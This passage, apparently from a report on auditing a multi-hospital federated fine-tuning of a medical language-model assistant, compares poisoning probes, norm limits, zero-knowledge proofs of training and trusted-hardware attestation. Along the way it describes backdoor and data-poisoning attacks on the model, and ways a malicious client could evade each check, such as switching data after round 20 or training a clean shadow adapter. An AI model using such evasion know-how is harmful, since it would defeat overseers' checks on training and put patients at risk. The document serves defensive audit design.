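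Tao and colleagues tried three ways of computing v. The step-level version scores the adapter after every local training step and uses the share of steps that looked benign, giving older rounds less weight. The client-level version scores only the final update of each round and averages over rounds. In the shadow-level version, every client trains a second adapter only for the probe to score, and it never enters the shared model. If a share ρ of this adapter's steps looks malicious, the trust weight is (1 − ρ)⁷, so three suspicious steps out of ten reduce it to about 0.08.

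The test federation had ten clients with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, three randomly chosen clients trained an adapter of 3.41 million parameters for ten steps. Honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations from one of two collections, LMSYS-Chat or WildChat, and malicious clients trained on harmful question-and-answer pairs. A pattern-matching program then scored the safety of the model's answers to harmful requests. The table gives this rule-based score, where higher is safer, for runs in which malicious clients used the BeaverTails collection. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that keeps several updates, and DnC and LASA are later filtering rules.

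| Clients and defence | Llama-3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat | Llama-3.1-8B, WildChat | Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No malicious clients | 90.8 | 84.8 | 97.7 | 97.3 |
| 30% malicious, no defence | 51.7 | 49.4 | 60.8 | 61.4 |
| 30% malicious, Multi-Krum | 60.2 | 46.0 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| 30% malicious, DnC | 60.0 | 48.7 | 80.6 | 76.5 |
| 30% malicious, LASA | 61.7 | 45.6 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
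| 30% malicious, step-level probe | 88.9 | 80.6 | 70.4 | 83.7 |
| 30% malicious, client-level probe | 84.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 | 83.9 |
| 30% malicious, shadow-level probe | 91.9 | 79.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 |

In the first column, the closest match to the hospitals' assistant, the best of seven older rules recovered only ten of the 39 lost points, while the shadow-level probe recovered all of them. The damage was even greater on a stricter measure, in which a language model judged 75.8% of the answers safe with no malicious clients, 14.8% with 30% malicious clients and no defence, and 77.1% with the shadow-level probe. The probe lengthened training only from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40, but the shadow adapter doubled the memory needed.

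The probes did less well on Qwen. With LMSYS-Chat, the step-level and client-level probes did worse than Multi-Krum and much worse than DnC, and only the shadow-level probe clearly beat both.

The test also put the older rules at a disadvantage, because they had only three updates to compare in each round. With three malicious clients among ten, at least two of the three chosen clients will be malicious in about 18% of rounds, and a rule that trusts the majority will then favour the malicious updates. Krum's formula hardly works at that size, since it leaves zero neighbours when n = 3 and f = 1. The ten hospitals all take part in every round, so the older rules might do better for them than they do in the table.

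### What the probe needs before it can work

The organisers need labelled malicious updates before training starts, so they have to guess what an attacker will do. Tao and colleagues built the probe's training examples from the same datasets that the clients later used, although they excluded overlapping samples. The probe may therefore have learned to tell BeaverTails from LMSYS-Chat partly by style and length, which have nothing to do with harm. They didn't test it on a backdoor, or against an attacker who knew how it worked. A letter with a wrong dose differs from a correct one by only a digit or two, so training on it would probably leave a much fainter signal in the update than training on instructions for a crime.

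The contractor would also have to build a new probe for each base model and start every hospital's adapter from the same random values used to build the probe. A starts out random, and the direction in which B first moves depends on A, so a probe trained with one set of starting values may not recognise updates from another.

The published error rates come from few cases. When 30% of clients were malicious, the client-level probe caught every malicious update and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 7.5% of the benign ones, depending on the data. These percentages are consistent with a sample of about 20 malicious and 40 benign updates. Even if the 20 malicious updates were independent, the probe could catch them all and still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. At a false-alarm rate of 7.5%, the coordinator would wrongly flag one of the seven honest hospitals about every other round.

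A determined attacker could get around the probe in several ways. The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so the step-level and client-level versions stop updating the trust weights after round 20. A client could behave well until then and switch to harmful data while keeping a high trust weight. It could also confine the harmful changes to layers after the first, which the probe doesn't read. The shadow-level version avoids the cut-off at round 20 and has the best scores in the table, but it is the easiest to fool. Those scores depend on malicious clients running the check honestly, because each client maintains its own shadow adapter. A dishonest hospital could train the shadow on clean letters and the real adapter on poisoned ones.

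Finally, the coordinator has to see each client's update. The step-level version scores the adapter after every local step, so clients must reveal more than they normally do in federated averaging, and these frequent updates leak more about their records.

### Why secure aggregation blocks these checks

The three hospitals North, East and South had updates of 12, 7 and 20, and the coordinator received the masked numbers 1, 23 and 15. Both sets add up to 39, but the true median is 12, while the median of the masked numbers is 15, which is meaningless. Assumpcao and Villas (2025), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, point out that secure aggregation preserves sums and averages but makes medians and trimmed means unworkable. Krum and the probe fail for the same reason.

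The conflict arises because each method guards against a different party. According to Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, work on privacy assumes a curious coordinator, so it hides the updates, while work on poisoning assumes malicious clients and an honest coordinator, so it lets the coordinator inspect them. The ten hospitals have reason to worry about both threats.

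Assumpcao and Villas avoid the conflict by testing only the merged model. Clients measure its loss on their own data and report the result. If the average loss is more than 25% above that of the last approved model, the coordinator discards the round and restores the approved model. Each client that trained in the bad round also loses 15% of its reputation, which makes the coordinator less likely to pick it again. In a simulation with 12 clients and a small synthetic dataset, this method kept accuracy near 80% even though one client sent random noise instead of updates.

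This method would help the hospitals less, because all ten train in every round and would lose reputation together. Restoring an earlier model would still be useful against sabotage, but a backdoor would go undetected because it barely changes the loss on ordinary letters.

A simpler solution would be to do without secure aggregation. If each hospital adds the full privacy noise to its own training, the coordinator can run any of the rules above on individual updates, but the merged model will be noisier. Nobody seems to have tested whether a probe still works on updates that noisy. The screening could also run inside trusted hardware, which can process the updates without revealing them to the coordinator.

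### Proving that a hidden update obeys a limit

Cryptography offers a way to keep secure aggregation and still check something about each update. The client runs the check itself and proves that the update passed. The simplest useful check is a norm limit, which caps the length of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose the limit is 6 and a hospital's update has two entries, 3 and 4, so its length is 5. The proof goes roughly like this:

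1. The hospital rounds its entries to whole numbers and publishes a commitment to each. It uses a kind of commitment that others can add up unopened, so that commitments to 3 and 5 combine into a commitment to 8.
2. It works out how far it is below the limit, using squares to avoid the square root: 6² − (3² + 4²) = 11. It commits to this number as well, and proves in zero knowledge that the number follows from the committed entries.
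3. It proves that 11 isn't negative by committing to its binary digits, 1011, and proving that each is 0 or 1 and that together they make 11. An update of (6, 8) would give 36 − 100 = −64. In the wrap-around arithmetic that these proofs use, −64 turns into an enormous number, which doesn't fit into the few digits allowed. A similar proof keeps each entry small enough that its square can't wrap around.
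4. The coordinator checks the proofs and excludes any hospital whose proof fails.
5. It combines the commitments of the remaining hospitals and compares the result with the sum that secure aggregation gave it. If a hospital proved one update and sent another, the two don't match.

The last step matters most to an auditor, because without it the proof could be about any update. Nguyen and Thai use the same sequence of commitment, proof and matching for a check against backdoors. The proof shows that the client ran the check but, as they stress, is not itself a defence, so the protection depends on how well the check works.

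### Three systems and what they cost

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) is an early system of this kind that can enforce any public rule that a client's update either passes or fails. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes, into shares and gives one share of each to every other client. The other clients check the proof together without seeing the update, then add up only the shares of updates that passed. Because some clients may lie during the check, the system uses an error-correcting code to recover the right answer as long as few enough shares are false. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, each iteration took 2.4 seconds for a model that recognises handwritten digits.

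Ten hospitals, three of them bad, would fall just outside this guarantee. An honest hospital sends its update out as nine shares, and rebuilding the update takes four, one more than the three bad hospitals hold. The code then works only if twice the number of false shares is less than 9 − 4 + 1 = 6. With three false shares, twice the number is exactly 6, so the condition fails. Adding one more honest hospital would meet it.

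The system of Fan and colleagues replaces the norm limit with a more demanding check called FLTrust. A server trains on a small trusted dataset to get a reference update g*, and each client's weight depends on how closely its own update g points in the same direction:

trust score = max(0, (g* · g) / (‖g*‖ ‖g‖))

An update in the same direction scores 1, and one at a right angle or wider scores 0. Each client calculates its own score, encrypts its weighted update, and proves in zero knowledge that it did both correctly. One server adds up the encrypted updates and another decrypts the total, so privacy depends on the two servers not working together. With two clients, a round took 8.5 seconds for 9,000 parameters and 166 seconds for 304,000. Encryption and decryption took most of that time. The 803-byte proof took 8.4 seconds to make at the larger size and 0.7 seconds to check.

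*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tests how each hidden update performs on other clients' private data. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a share of the inputs that is meaningless by itself, and together compute a result that none could compute alone. The computers measure whether a client's update raises accuracy on examples from a committee of other clients, drop the most extreme scores, and keep the best updates. If m clients may be malicious, the committee has 2m + 1 members (seven for the hospitals), so honest members are always in the majority.

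| System | What it checks | Largest model timed | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL, by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues | Any public pass-or-fail rule for one update | Handwritten-digit classifier, 100 clients | 2.4 seconds |
| ByzSFL, by Fan and colleagues | Direction compared with a trusted reference | 304,000 parameters, 2 clients | 166 seconds |
| SLVR, by Choi and colleagues | Length, and accuracy on other clients' data | ResNet-18, an image classifier that usually has about 11 million parameters, 10 clients | 207 seconds for length and 262 for accuracy on a fast local network; 419 and 2,085 on a slower one |

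None of these papers tests a language-model adapter, but we can make a rough estimate from their timings. The adapter used by Tao and colleagues has about 11 times as many parameters as the largest model in ByzSFL. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of parameters, a round would take about half an hour and each client would upload about 1.4 gigabytes. That would be tolerable for hospitals that merge only ten times. ResNet-18 is already as large as many adapters, so SLVR's length check should be practical too.

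SLVR's accuracy check would take much more computation. To see how an adapter performs, the computers would have to run the whole 8-billion-parameter model on shared secrets for every word of every test letter. That model has about 700 times as many parameters as ResNet-18, and Choi and colleagues describe scaling to larger models as computationally intensive. So the hospitals could probably prove that an update is short or points in a particular direction, but testing in secret how it makes the assistant behave would probably take too much computation.

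### What a norm limit proves about safety

A norm limit does stop one serious attack. Without it, a hospital with a weight of 10% could multiply its update by ten before sending it and have as much influence as if it had trained the model alone. With a limit of L, that hospital can move the shared model by at most L/10 in a round.

But the limit doesn't restrict an update's direction. If the three unvouched hospitals stay just under it and push the same way, they can move the model by 0.3L in each round, and up to 3L over ten rounds. The organisers can't make L very small, because honest updates have to fit under it. A hospital that follows the program exactly but trains on poisoned letters will send an update of normal length and can truthfully prove that it is within the limit. The probe experiment supports this point, since the probe divides every update by its length before scoring it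 and so detects harmful updates without using their size.

How well a norm limit works can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Choi and colleagues trained a model to sort small photographs into ten classes, with 10% of the clients malicious. A norm limit based on the typical update kept accuracy at 78% to 79% against three simple attacks. Accuracy fell to 22% when the attacker designed its updates around the limit, compared with 73% for SLVR. These attackers were trying to reduce the model's accuracy, and such a drop is easy to notice. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants accuracy to stay high, and would probably pass SLVR's check as well.

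In the hospitals' audit, a proved norm limit is therefore evidence for the training claim, because it shows that no hospital had more than its share of influence, but it isn't evidence for the behaviour claim. If the hospitals can accept the extra noise, they will probably learn more by letting the coordinator see individual updates, run Krum and a probe on them, and save every alarm for the auditor. They should visit a hospital that triggers an alarm before excluding it, since the alarm could be false. Ding's *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that pass inspection individually can be harmful once merged, so the merged model needs its own test.

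## Proving the training run or its result with cryptography

A proof that a hospital's update is within the norm limit doesn't show where the update came from. A stronger proof would establish that the hospital computed the update by running the agreed program on the records behind its published digest, which is the core of the hospitals' training claim. Cryptographers know how to build such a proof, but it takes so much computation that it has mostly been limited to models far smaller than the hospitals' assistant. Other researchers prove only how the finished model scores on a test, which takes much less computation but supports the behaviour claim instead of the training claim.

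### How ZkAudit proves a training run

Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system called ZkAudit that proves both the training and the answers to later questions about the data. In the hospital case, each hospital would be a trainer and go through these steps:

1. The trainer publishes a commitment to every training example and sorts the commitments alphabetically.
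2. It takes random bits from a public, timestamped source and uses them to set the order in which training will go through the examples.
3. For each batch, it computes the new weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that they follow from the old weights and the committed examples.
4. It publishes the proofs and a commitment to the final weights.
5. Later, an auditor sends a program F that takes the data and the weights as input. The trainer runs F and publishes the output, with a proof that F ran on the same data and weights as in the training.

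The random order matters because a trainer who chooses the order can influence the model without changing any records. Souly and colleagues' attack, for instance, needed far fewer poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning than at the end. A random order prevents a dishonest hospital from putting its poisoned letters where they work best.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step. Proof systems handle only whole numbers, which they can add and multiply but not divide. ZkAudit therefore multiplies every value by a scale factor and rounds it. With a factor of 2¹⁵, a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 328. Multiplying two scaled numbers scales the result twice, so the trainer has to divide it again. To prove that b is a divided by c, rounded to the nearest whole number, the trainer supplies b and a remainder r and shows that

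2a + c = 2c · b + r, with 0 ≤ r < 2c

For a = 8 and c = 3, this gives 19 = 6 · 3 + 1, so b is 3. Earlier systems rounded down, which would have given 2. On three small image networks, rounding down reduced accuracy by 9.6 to 11.3 percentage points. For functions that addition and multiplication can't express, such as exponentials, the trainer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

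### What ZkAudit costs and what it can answer

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues timed the proof of one training step on a single image for MobileNet v2, a small image classifier. Generating the proof took between 47.5 and 328.3 seconds, depending on the scale factor, and checking it took about 10 milliseconds. The proof was 9 kilobytes.

The researchers trained the models in full but only estimated the cost of the proofs, without proving any complete run. At the slowest setting, proving one pass over their set of 15,557 skin images would take 59 days on one machine. The cheapest setting that stayed within 1% of ordinary accuracy would cost an estimated $282. The whole-number arithmetic itself lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets.

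The audits in the fifth step are cheaper, because most of them need no further training.

| Audit | What the trainer proves | Data | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censorship | Where one item ranks compared with a random sample of others | Film ratings | $0.42 for an estimate within 5%; $10.59 within 1% |
| Copyright | That every training image differs enough from a protected one | 1,020 flower images | $108 |
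| Demographic disparity | Summary statistics about groups in the data | The same images | $108 |
| Counterfactual | How the results change when the inputs do, by training twice | Film ratings | $8,456 |

With this part of ZkAudit, an auditor could ask each hospital how many of its letters fall outside 2019 to 2025, or contain a dose above a stated limit, and get a number with a proof attached. A screening report depends on the hospital's honesty, but the proof would guarantee that the agreed program produced the number from the same records that trained the model. Checking dates needs no neural network, so it should cost much less per record than the copyright audit.

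ZkAudit has two limitations that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues call major. It reveals the model's architecture, which doesn't matter for an open-weight assistant. It also doesn't protect against poisoned data, because correct training on poisoned letters still produces a valid proof. The auditor could find such letters with a suitable program F, but would have to know what to look for.

### Why proofs of training do not reach large models

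Kaizen, a 2024 system, needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million parameters, according to figures from earlier papers collected in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. A hospital that trained on ten letters at a time would need that many steps over its ten rounds, with a model about 800 times as large as VGG-11. Bigger batches would mean fewer steps, but each proof would have to cover more letters. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) estimates that proving a VGG-11 run of 150 passes over the data would take 118,671 hours, or more than 13 years.

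According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither Kaizen nor zkDL, a 2023 system, implements softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities. An image classifier can avoid softmax by training with a different loss, but a typical language model uses it in every layer to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. Proving softmax also takes a lot of computation.

Proving that a trainer added the noise for differential privacy is harder still, because the program must clip each record's gradient separately. Confidential-DPproof (2024) can do this, but Liang and colleagues report that it took about 100 hours for a simple classifier with 41,000 parameters, and the auditor had to stay online throughout. A small adapter for the hospitals' assistant might have 10 million trained parameters inside a model of 8 billion, so for now the hospitals can't expect to prove their stated ε this way.

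### Claims about LoRA fine-tuning

LoRA should reduce the computation needed to prove a training run, but by less than the adapter's small size suggests. Although the trainer has to prove updates to only a few million parameters, computing those updates requires running each training example forward through the entire frozen model and propagating the error back through most of it. The proof has to cover both passes.

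*VeriLoRA* (2025) presents zkLoRA as the first system to prove LoRA fine-tuning of large language models, including the forward and backward passes and the parameter updates. The paper claims zkLoRA works on billion-parameter models, and lists lower hardware requirements and shorter proving times as goals for future work. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider the overhead of such proofs prohibitive and say it restricts the method to LoRA.

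*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) makes stronger claims. Its protocol commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree. The program computes a digest of every record, then a digest of every pair of digests, and so on until one digest is left. The trainer can show that a record belongs to a tree of 10,000 by providing only 14 other digests. Each record also carries labels for its source, licence and preparation, and the trainer can prove that it stayed within a quota, such as at most 5% medical records, without revealing which records it used.

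They report that proving one training step took 16.8 seconds with adapters of rank 8 and 31.2 seconds with rank 16, on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. Four GPUs (the processors normally used for training) combined 10,000 step proofs into one in 8.7 minutes, and a laptop checked the final proof in less than 0.2 seconds. The proof-friendly arithmetic raised perplexity by 2% to 3%. When the team secretly changed the learning rate during a run, the proof failed.

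The description of the experiments doesn't name the base model or give its size, so nobody can tell whether these times would apply to the hospitals' assistant. If they did, a hospital could prove 10,000 steps at rank 8 in about two days. Doubling the rank also nearly doubled the proving time, which is odd because most of the arithmetic in each step happens in the frozen model and doesn't depend on the rank. The hospitals shouldn't plan around these times until someone repeats the experiments on a named model.

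Even a working version would depend on honest labels, because a hospital that mislabeled a 2017 letter as a 2021 letter could still produce a valid proof that it obeyed the rule on dates.

### Proving a score instead of the run

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving the training by proving only how the finished model performs. Their protocol, zkLLMPoT, works as follows:

1. The auditor decides what to measure and which scores would be acceptable. The trainer translates the model's architecture and the measurement into a fixed set of equations.
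2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor picks the test texts and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them, reports the score, and commits to the values that each layer produced along the way.
5. Working from the last layer back to the first, the trainer proves that each layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor checks that the proofs of neighbouring layers fit together, that the first layer's input really is the test text, and that the score is acceptable.

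The trainer commits to the weights before seeing the texts, so it can't tune the model to them. This deals with one risk in the hospital case, that the contractor might train the assistant on leaked test questions.

The proof for each layer uses a method called sumcheck, which lets the auditor verify a long sum without adding it up. Matrix products consist of such sums. In a small example, the trainer claims that g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy + 1 sums to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

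1. The trainer adds up over y alone and sends the result as a function of x, which is 7x + 2. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
2. The auditor picks a random x, say 5, where the function equals 37.
3. The trainer fixes x at 5 and sends what remains, 15y + 11. The auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
4. The auditor picks a random y, say 4, where this function equals 71. It then works out g(5, 4) itself and also gets 71.

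If the trainer had claimed 12, it would have had to send a false function in the first step. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false function would almost certainly be wrong at a random x, and the error would carry through to the last check. The method saves no work with two variables, but with 30 variables the sum has about a billion terms and the exchange takes only 30 rounds. In the real protocol, the auditor draws its random numbers from about 2²⁵⁵ possible values. The auditor can't see the weights, so it checks the final value against the commitment to them.

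### What Liang and colleagues timed

Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using a test text of 512 tokens. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. Checking a proof takes less than half a second. The trainer also has to commit to the weights once per model, which takes a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

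Liang and colleagues estimated these times by timing each kind of operation separately, on made-up numbers with the same dimensions as the public models, and adding up the results. They did not run a complete proof about a real model. The timings covered the large matrix products, the attention scores, softmax, normalisation and the activation functions. Softmax accounted for 56% to 64% of the time in the smaller models. In the comparison across model sizes, which includes the 13-billion figure, they interpolated the times for operations such as softmax from measurements at other sizes. They had the GPU to themselves, and saw slowdowns of up to 70 times when other users shared it. The results give good reason to expect that a full proof would take minutes, but nobody has yet reported one.

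A rough interpolation between the published times gives about 100 seconds per text for proofs with an 8-billion-parameter model, so the auditor's 2,000 harmful requests would take about 56 hours on one GPU. The hospitals' auditor doesn't need these proofs, because it will receive the adapter and can run the tests itself. However, the hospitals may have to treat the adapter as health data, so a proof would be useful to someone who isn't allowed to have the weights, such as a patients' organisation.

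That person would need to know what the score measures. For a safety check, Liang and colleagues suggest measuring the probability the model assigns to a set of refusals or toxic texts. The hospitals' behaviour claim is about how often the assistant gives harmful answers, and checking it requires generating and judging answers. A model might assign a low probability to a stock refusal and still answer safely in other words. The proof applies to a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, so the auditor also needs evidence that the copy behaves like the model the doctors use.

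A proved score can give better evidence that fine-tuning took place. Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An outsider could ask for a similar comparison of the base model and the assistant on discharge letters.

The same timings allow a rough estimate of how long it would take to prove the hospitals' entire run, which covers about a billion tokens, or nearly 2 million texts of 512 tokens. At 100 seconds per text, proving the forward passes alone would keep one GPU busy for about six years, and the backward passes would at least double that. A large enough group of machines could produce the proof, but it would take far more computation than the training itself.

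The timings also cast doubt on Akgül and colleagues' figures. Their stated batch of 64 texts contains 256 times as many tokens as one of Liang and colleagues' tests. Even at the fastest time for a model of around a billion parameters, proving the forward passes for that batch would take almost three hours. Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 seconds for a complete training step. Their method might be much more efficient, but it seems more likely that the model was very small or that each proof covered less than the stated batch.

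### Proving a property that involves the training data

Tan and colleagues propose a proof that is cheaper than proving the run but still uses the training data. It builds on a measure called sharpness, which is how much the loss L on the data can rise when someone changes the weights w slightly:

sharpness = max L(w + e) − L(w), over all changes e no longer than a small radius ρ

Models with low sharpness tend to do better on new data. Tan and colleagues argue that if a model sits in a small region of low sharpness, a single measurement can miss the sharp regions next to it. Their measure, directional sharpness, makes a series of small changes to the model, each based on a few training examples, and records the sharpness after every change. They report that it detected overfitted and backdoored models that test accuracy and ordinary sharpness had both missed.

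The proof took 88.87 minutes for VGG-11, compared with an estimated 118,671 hours to prove the training. But VGG-11 is an image network, and an 8-billion-parameter language model would take much longer. The method also assumes that the committed data are authentic. It might catch a hospital that commits to clean letters and then trains on poisoned ones, but Tan and colleagues did not set out to detect a hospital that commits to poisoned letters.

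### Spot checks of a recorded run

An auditor can also have the trainer record the run, then check random parts of it. Jin and colleagues built AFTune for customers who send their data to a cloud company for fine-tuning and want to know whether the company did the work. The company divides the run into blocks, such as four neighbouring layers over 16 steps. It saves the values that enter and leave each block and sends the customer a digest of them. Training still runs at nearly normal speed. Afterwards, the customer picks some blocks at random, and trusted hardware recomputes them and compares the results with the record.

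Recording increased the time to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 2,048 examples by 18%, from 62.8 to 74.0 seconds, and took up 131 gigabytes. At that rate, a hospital that makes ten passes over 10,000 letters would need about 6.4 terabytes, though an adapter should need less because its saved parameters take up little space. The saved values may reveal the patients' letters they come from, so the hospital would have to store the values as carefully as the letters.

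Random checks are good at finding widespread cheating and bad at finding a single altered step. If k of N steps are false and the auditor checks m of them, the chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, m) / C(N, m) ≈ 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵐ

where C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m steps from N. The table applies this to a hospital's 10,000 steps.

| Altered steps | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
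|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 25 | 22% | 53% | 93% |
| 100 (1% of the run) | 64% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The middle row is the number of steps a hospital would need to falsify to swap in 250 poisoned letters once each, ten per step. It is uncertain whether the assistant would learn a backdoor from letters it saw only once. A hospital that edits the weights directly needs to falsify only one step, and the auditor would have to check 95% of the run to have a 95% chance of finding it.

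AFTune has the same problem, although it checks blocks instead of whole steps. In one of Jin and colleagues' calculations, an attacker altered 10% of the parameters at a single step, and checking half of the blocks found the change only half the time. A customer mainly worried about swapped data can do better by checking only the blocks that read the input. For an attack with 1,401 poisoned examples, checking 10% of those blocks gave a 90% chance of detection.

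The auditor has to choose the blocks after the trainer has handed over all the digests, because a trainer who knows which steps won't be checked can cheat in those. The auditor also has to accept small differences, because processors round numbers differently. Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide within this tolerance. Poisoning the weights took changes orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences. When they checked a model's answers instead of its training, the tolerance needed for the common 16-bit format was large enough to hide some attacks, so they recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers.

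AFTune protects a customer who supplies the data and distrusts the company doing the training. In the hospital case, each hospital both supplies the data and does the training. Spot checks could catch a hospital that alters its update or trains on letters it didn't commit to, but they can't catch one that commits to poisoned letters and trains on them correctly.

vTune is a simpler method, in which the customer adds a backdoor of its own to the training data and later checks whether the model responds to it. According to Jin and colleagues, it catches only a company that skips the fine-tuning entirely and returns the base model. The hospitals would also have to put up with a deliberate backdoor in a medical assistant.

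### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment doesn't show that a hospital's records were true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted system can guarantee that a weather report came from a certain site, but not that the report is correct.

The hospitals could narrow this gap with digital signatures. If a hospital's record system signed each letter when the doctor filed it, a proof could require every training record to come from a letter with a valid signature and date. This would make it harder to insert forged letters afterwards, though a dishonest doctor could still file a false one. Signing new letters would not help verify those already in the archive. Hospital staff also remove names and shorten letters before training, so the text would no longer match the signature unless the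 proof covered those edits.

A proved score covers only the texts the auditor chose, so a backdoored assistant can get an excellent score with a valid proof if none of those texts contains the trigger. The auditor also needs new texts after every update, because the contractor has seen the old ones and could train the next version on them.

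## Running training and audits inside trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof of the hospitals' whole training run would take far more computation than the run itself. Trusted hardware provides evidence with less computation, because it runs a program in protected memory, often at close to normal speed, and attests which program it ran. The hospitals then have to trust the chip maker and whoever reviewed the program.

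### How attestation works

Suppose the university computing centre runs the contractor's training program on a server with trusted hardware. A hospital is willing to send its records there, but only if the server is running the agreed program. They can settle this as follows:

1. When the server starts, the processor computes a digest of everything it loads, from the firmware and operating system up to the program itself. Engineers call these digests measurements.
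2. The program creates a pair of keys inside the protected memory, which is often called an enclave. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but decrypting them takes the private key, which never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs the measurements and the public key together, using a secret key that the machine's owner can't extract from the chip. The signed statement is the attestation.
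4. The hospital checks the signature with the chip maker's public key. It also builds the program from the published source code, computes its digest, and compares that with the measurement.
5. If the two match, the hospital encrypts its records with the enclave's public key and uploads them.

In larger systems, a separate key service checks the attestation and gives decryption keys only to programs that pass. If the contractor changed one line of the program after the hospitals approved it, the measurement would differ and the server would not get the keys.

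A GPU has to pass a similar test. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), an NVIDIA GPU supplies its own signed report and releases its session keys only after the whole chain of signatures has been verified.

An attestation identifies the program, but it provides no evidence that the program is any good or that the data are genuine.

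### Google's move from phones to attested servers

Google has used attestation to rebuild the federated learning system behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, which Google Research announced in a post of the same name on 2 October 2026. Previously, each phone computed a gradient from its owner's data and sent it to Google. Now each phone encrypts the training data and uploads it, and attested servers do all the training.

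The data now leaves the phone, which federated learning was originally meant to avoid. In 2024, Google proposed redefining federated learning to require that clients keep control of their data and of which programs may use it, wherever the computation happens.

Each upload carries an access policy containing the full text of the Python program that may process the data and digests of the software that runs it. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists both this policy and the key service's software. The key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives decryption keys only to servers that match the policy.

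| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone sends | Gradients | Encrypted training data |
| Contributions used for a Japanese model | 8.5 million devices over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads, collected in about 6 days |
| Noise multiplier needed for equal privacy, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy loss of the English model in a live test (zCDP) | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time for that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

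The old system could use a phone only while it was charging, on Wi-Fi and able to finish its share of a round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 76% never contributed. A phone in the new system has much less to do, so interruptions rarely stop it from uploading.

Having all the uploads available also reduces the noise that privacy requires. The English model trained for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 contributions in each, or 32.5 million in all. The servers could spread these contributions evenly over 11.8 million uploads, so no device took part more than three times. In the old system, a device could take part up to eight times, and hiding its contributions took nearly twice as much noise.

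zCDP is another measure of privacy loss, and smaller values are again more private. By a standard conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵, the two values in the table correspond to an ε of about 6.1 for the old model and 3.4 for the new one. In the live test, with 3.5 million devices in each group, the new model did about as well as the old one on typing speed and on how often people changed its suggestions. The abstract also promises better accuracy, but the gains in this test were in privacy and training time.

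A dishonest operator could try to remove the noise by crashing the program and restarting it from an old save. Each restart would release the same round's model with fresh noise, and averaging four such releases would halve the noise. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, say that having to carry information from round to round makes it harder to protect this kind of training from a malicious server. To prevent repeated releases, Google's key service tracks the latest one. If a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart only from a save made at the end of any round from 200 to 205.

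### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can verify the privacy protections in Google's system, but not the safety of the models it trains. Anyone can read the program in the public log, see how it adds noise, and rebuild the server software from source to check its digest, without owning a phone that takes part. These checks don't show whether the training text was harmful or whether the finished model behaves well.

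The design has a gap that threatens safety but not privacy. The operator can load extra material while the program runs, including an unpublished procedure that transforms each user's data. Daly and colleagues point out that this doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the program applies the procedure to each user separately and adds noise afterwards. But a hidden procedure could also insert a trigger into thousands of records, and the published program would then train on them while the privacy guarantee still held. An auditor relying on such a system would have to require that it load nothing unpublished, or at least that the program record a digest of whatever it loads.

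Also, Google has so far used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, and the hospitals' program would have to run a base model 800 times as large. Daly and colleagues say that models much larger than Google's may need GPUs in the attested servers.

### Whether the same program could check the data for safety

Daly and colleagues don't describe a safety filter, so its feasibility is an inference from the design. It seems a fairly safe one, because the servers can run any Python program that the access policy names. For the hospitals, an attested program could do the following:

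1. Decrypt each hospital's dataset and compare it with the digest the hospital published.
2. Check every letter for forbidden dates, dangerous doses and harmful text.
3. Remove the flagged letters, or stop if there are too many.
4. Train on the remaining letters with the agreed privacy noise.
5. Release the adapter and a noisy count of the flagged letters.

Using a single program to both screen and train on each letter would stop a hospital from screening one folder and training on another. It would also make the filter harder to probe, because the hospitals would commit to their letters before anyone saw a result.

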